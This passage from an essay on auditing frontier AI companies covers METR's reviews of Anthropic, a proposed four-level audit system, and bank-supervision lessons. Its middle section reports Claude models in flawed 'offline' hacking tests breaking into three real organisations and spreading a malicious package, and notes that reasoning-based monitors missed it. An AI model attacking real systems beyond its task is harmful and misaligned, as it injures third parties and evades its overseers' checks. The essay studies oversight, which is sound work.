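Anthropic cut a great deal from the review for which METR had seen the most, and nothing from those for which METR had seen relatively little. That's unsurprising, since METR had far more confidential information to reveal in November. Giving evaluators better access therefore won't necessarily give the public more evidence, and the main benefit may be a better-informed verdict.

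Reviewers may soften their work if they know a company could veto it, even if the company never does. METR says that in response to Anthropic's comments on October's review, it made small changes to wording and improved part of its method, but didn't change any conclusions. The new arrangement removes the veto, so readers at least don't have to wonder whether any reviews were blocked.

### Who pays METR, and who chose it

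Enron paid its auditor, but METR says it takes no money from the companies it checks and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Foundations and individuals provide most of its funding, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR accepts extensive free use of the companies' models, which it needs for testing and research. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is worth millions of dollars and that METR therefore isn't financially independent. Even if METR paid full price, it would still depend on the companies, because it couldn't easily study the newest models without their cooperation.

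Gyges also points to personal connections. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and, with three others, wrote the 2025 pilot report that METR reviewed.

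Gyges says $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects, without proof, that the money was always meant for METR. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its assessments any that remain.

These connections would probably disqualify a financial auditor. They haven't stopped METR from publishing severe criticism of Anthropic, including a finding that one report was far from adequate. But friendly reviewers are more likely to give a company the benefit of the doubt about things they can't check, and readers of METR's reviews couldn't tell if METR had done so.

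METR is also small, with about 35 employees according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but they can't follow everything Anthropic does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations in October.

Anthropic picked all three of its evaluators, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Unlike an auditor, METR wouldn't lose a fee, but it could lose the view inside the company that makes its work valuable, along with the chance to warn anyone about the next model.

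Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce this problem. Its members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The Trust can request an outside review, but neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have said publicly whether the Trust has ever done so. In METR's published accounts, Anthropic's staff supplied the materials and answered the questions.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the Trust as having a say, along with the board and the chief executive, over big advances in capabilities. The Trust could use that say better if it asked an evaluator its own questions and received the unredacted answers. It would also help if evaluators knew they could take a serious concern to someone other than the managers who grant their access.

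### No hard case yet

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026. Those conclusions may all have been correct, but METR's agreement means nobody has seen how the process works when an evaluator decides that a company is wrong and the danger is high.

No company is known to have deliberately given METR a false account, so nobody can calculate how often its reviews would catch one. The reviews have caught an incorrect answer about training, a miscounted survey response and a public statement that left out important uncertainty. Anthropic supplied the information that exposed each of these problems, but a company hiding a failed test might withhold such information.

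Employee-like access makes this sort of concealment harder. Six people who can read internal documents and talk to colleagues may come across a discrepancy they had not known to ask about, as OpenAI's outside directors did in a hallway. To prevent this, someone inside the company would have to keep the relevant records from all six, and each additional person involved might tell them.

### Companies that have granted less access

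METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of companies' own risk reports, and all five are of Anthropic's reports. METR therefore knows more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about its competitors', and has published more criticism of Anthropic. Readers who compare companies by counting METR's criticisms could favour the most secretive company.

OpenAI has granted more limited access. In October 2026, it let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend three weeks stress-testing its internal monitoring. They found previously unknown problems, as a METR employee had in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. METR has also tested OpenAI's models before release and investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

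Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, and Amazon has worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. None of the three appears to have announced an arrangement with METR like Anthropic's. METR's list of companies it has worked with on such assessments doesn't include Elon Musk's AI company or any Chinese developer, though some of them may use other evaluators.

In the spring of 2026, METR gave Google, Meta and OpenAI each a private report on the company's own models, before anyone decided what the public could see. Directors at these companies can already ask management for the full report and for a list of what the company didn't allow METR to publish.

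## Proposals for audits of frontier AI companies

METR has negotiated its access to each company separately, so its reviews are hard to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard system in which outside experts would use confidential information to check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Some of his co-authors work for METR and similar organisations, which could gain work if companies adopted the idea.

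### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the company. Suppose auditors test a company's public chatbot and find that its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which the company could still be dangerous:

- Its own researchers may be using a more powerful model without those safeguards.
- Staff may change a filter or add a new tool the week after the audit.
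- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when other software breaks the task into innocent-looking steps.
- Thieves may be able to copy the model from a poorly protected server and run it with no safeguards at all.

The auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Records of computing power use can reveal a model that nobody mentioned. Interviews can show who wrote a safety report and what pressure they were under. An audit this broad could cover claims that outsiders can't test, such as whether a company monitors its employees' use of unreleased models.

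### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
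| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, internal safety arguments, decision records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, record or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
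| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and physical tests of chips | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

An auditor's report of no serious problems at AAL-1 would mean that nothing glaring turned up in a few weeks. At AAL-3, the same report would mean that the company's claims are very likely true, though a determined sceptic still shouldn't rely on them when the stakes are extremely high.

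Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for every company whose models are less than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits.

### Verification that withstands deception

Audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to fool the auditors would have a good chance of succeeding. In the invented example of the AI company whose staff removed a failed test from a safety review, AAL-1 auditors would probably see only the final results. AAL-2 auditors might find the failed test in the logs, unless the company left it out of the sample. AAL-3 auditors could search all the logs, but somebody might already have deleted the record of the test.

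AAL-4 is meant to deal with that. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to put a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next one. If someone later deleted a failed test, the fingerprints would no longer match, and the auditors would notice.

It's harder to show that the company isn't hiding something it never logged. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all its computing power. Suppose a company has 50,000 AI chips and runs them for 90 days, a total of 4.5 million chip-days. The auditors can match 98% of that to known work, which leaves 90,000 chip-days unexplained. If training a new frontier model takes a million chip-days, the company can't have trained one in secret on those chips. But it might need only 500 chip-days to strip the safeguards from a model it already has, and the auditors could easily miss that. They could also miss chips that the company rented elsewhere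 under another name.

The proposal therefore also relies on employees, who could earn a reward for revealing hidden computing or theft. This seems sensible given how much rewards mattered in exposing healthcare fraud. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it.

Much of this wasn't possible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and guessed that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a fact about its data without revealing the data, were too slow for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried testing models inside sealed hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small models. It was also still possible to carry a model out of the building on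 a USB stick.

### The tests that weren't offline

Anthropic made a mistake in 2026 that shows what the levels might catch. The company was testing how well its Claude models could hack by asking each one to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

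As a result, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one case, it got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The security company Irregular had built the test environments, and Anthropic said neither company had known about the connection. Irregular said its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

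Anthropic found the problem in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It later found a fourth incident, from January, so the error had gone unnoticed for about six months.

If a director had asked in June whether these tests ran offline, an executive could have sincerely said yes, and a lie detector would not have caught the error. Checking the answer against the written instructions wouldn't have helped either, because they contained the same mistake. Somebody had to test the connection, much as researchers had to measure Volkswagen's exhaust on the road.

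AAL-1 auditors would probably have missed it. They rely heavily on the company's description of its tests and would most likely have run their own tests on their own machines. Hiring an outside expert wasn't enough by itself, because an outside expert had built the faulty environments.

AAL-2 includes repeating some of the company's tests and reading samples of its logs. Whether auditors at this level would have found the break-ins depends on what they looked for. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs, and only six involved the break-ins it reported. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much more effective. If one run in 20 had used a connected machine (an invented figure), checking 60 random runs would have had a 95% chance of finding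 at least one. The auditors would have had to check this before repeating any tests, or they might have caused another break-in.

AAL-3's continuous monitoring would probably have caught the break-ins, but Anthropic's experience gives some reason for doubt. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they missed the malicious package because they relied on the model's reasoning and treated everything as simulated. Its newer live monitors, which can block an action, did catch the package. The auditors would also have needed authority over both Anthropic's and Irregular's systems.

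An AAL-4 audit would very likely have found the connection, but it would have been a needlessly expensive way to find it. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped.

The prospect of outside review did help. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts to give METR, which had agreed to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

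Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic had treated what the model said it believed as good evidence of what it actually believed, and a director can easily make the same mistake about an executive.

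### What happened when examiners worked inside banks

Brundage and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside AI companies, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Bank examiners have legal authority to see confidential records and question staff, but they have still missed serious problems, or found them and failed to get them fixed.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and as a result looked less hard for problems and didn't follow up forcefully on those they found. Staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their conclusions. One employee said that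 within three weeks of starting the job they saw "capture", in which supervisors start to take the industry's side.

This could easily happen at an AI company. An evaluator who works there every day needs the staff to explain unfamiliar systems, and may come to like the staff and share their assumptions. Some evaluators already have friends at the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing such ties and requiring a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. Rotating evaluators might also help, although each new one would have to learn the company's systems.

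Supervisors can also notice a problem but act too slowly, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that in 2020, 2021 and 2022 supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and supervisors were planning to lower its rating for this risk. The review blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but it also criticised supervisors for spending too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus.

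The assurance levels grade how confident an auditor is, not whether the company acts on the findings. A private auditor could find that a company's tests were connected to the internet but have no power to stop the tests. Legal power alone wouldn't be enough, since the Federal Reserve had plenty and still acted too slowly. It would help to agree on the consequences in advance, such as requiring the company to suspend a type of test until the auditor has confirmed the repair.

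### Objections to the proposal

Cost is probably the weakest objection to auditing the biggest companies. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that California counts as a large developer 0.2% of its annual revenue. Staff time and any delay to a release could cost more than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some costs and would save the expensive levels of auditing for the greatest risks. They also want every frontier company to take part, so that careful companies don't bear a cost their competitors avoid.

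Protecting company secrets is harder, because each auditor who sees how a company trains its models could leak that information. The proposal borrows methods from company mergers, such as secure rooms and giving different people access to different parts of the information. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and the company's board would get the full report. This would help directors, who wouldn't have to rely on the chief executive's account of what the auditors found. The public would still have to trust the auditor, as it does now when METR's evidence is redacted.

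There may also be too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting specialists in fields such as biological weapons work under a lead auditor. They would allow recent employees of AI companies to do narrow technical jobs but not to lead an audit. These ideas are reasonable, but expanding the field quickly could fill it with auditors who can do little more than complete a checklist. The proposal therefore includes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron.

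The most serious objection is that companies would choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did. Brundage and colleagues accept that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They would ban fees that depend on the audit's result, make auditors disclose their financial ties and stop them from relying too heavily on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways to pay auditors. Someone other than the company's managers should also control the auditors' access.

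### The industry's plan and the White House deadline

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the three-company effort on 15 September. The body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the industry organization that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

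Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI safety body that would write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors, among other tasks, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The companies hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or who would have to join. 李 also reports a worry that the body could shut out competitors, especially those that publish their models for anyone to use.

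The comparison with FINRA is rather generous. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The AI companies planned to start their group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They don't appear to have launched it yet. Unless a law required membership, a company that disliked the group's findings could presumably leave.

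On 3 December, the White House AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for the companies to hire outside safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the underlying accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

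By the end of January, the companies are also supposed to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether the companies are keeping to the accord. But nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that these controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Four weeks is long enough to sign a contract with an auditor but not to complete a serious audit. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to do AAL-1 work on its safest product, so a director should ask which systems the auditor can examine and who will receive the full report.

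### Audit bills in Congress

Congress has not yet required audits of frontier AI companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require them, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has since backed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Lori Trahan, who cosponsored the original, now has a revised version that Obernolte has not formally backed.

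*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
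| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before release or internal use |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Brundage and colleagues would rather leave most auditing to private organisations under public oversight, because they doubt governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for fees or access, though, and officials could act on what the evaluators found. The evaluators could still become as deferential as the supervisors Beim described.

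None of these arrangements would work well without good records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the original FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argued that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028.
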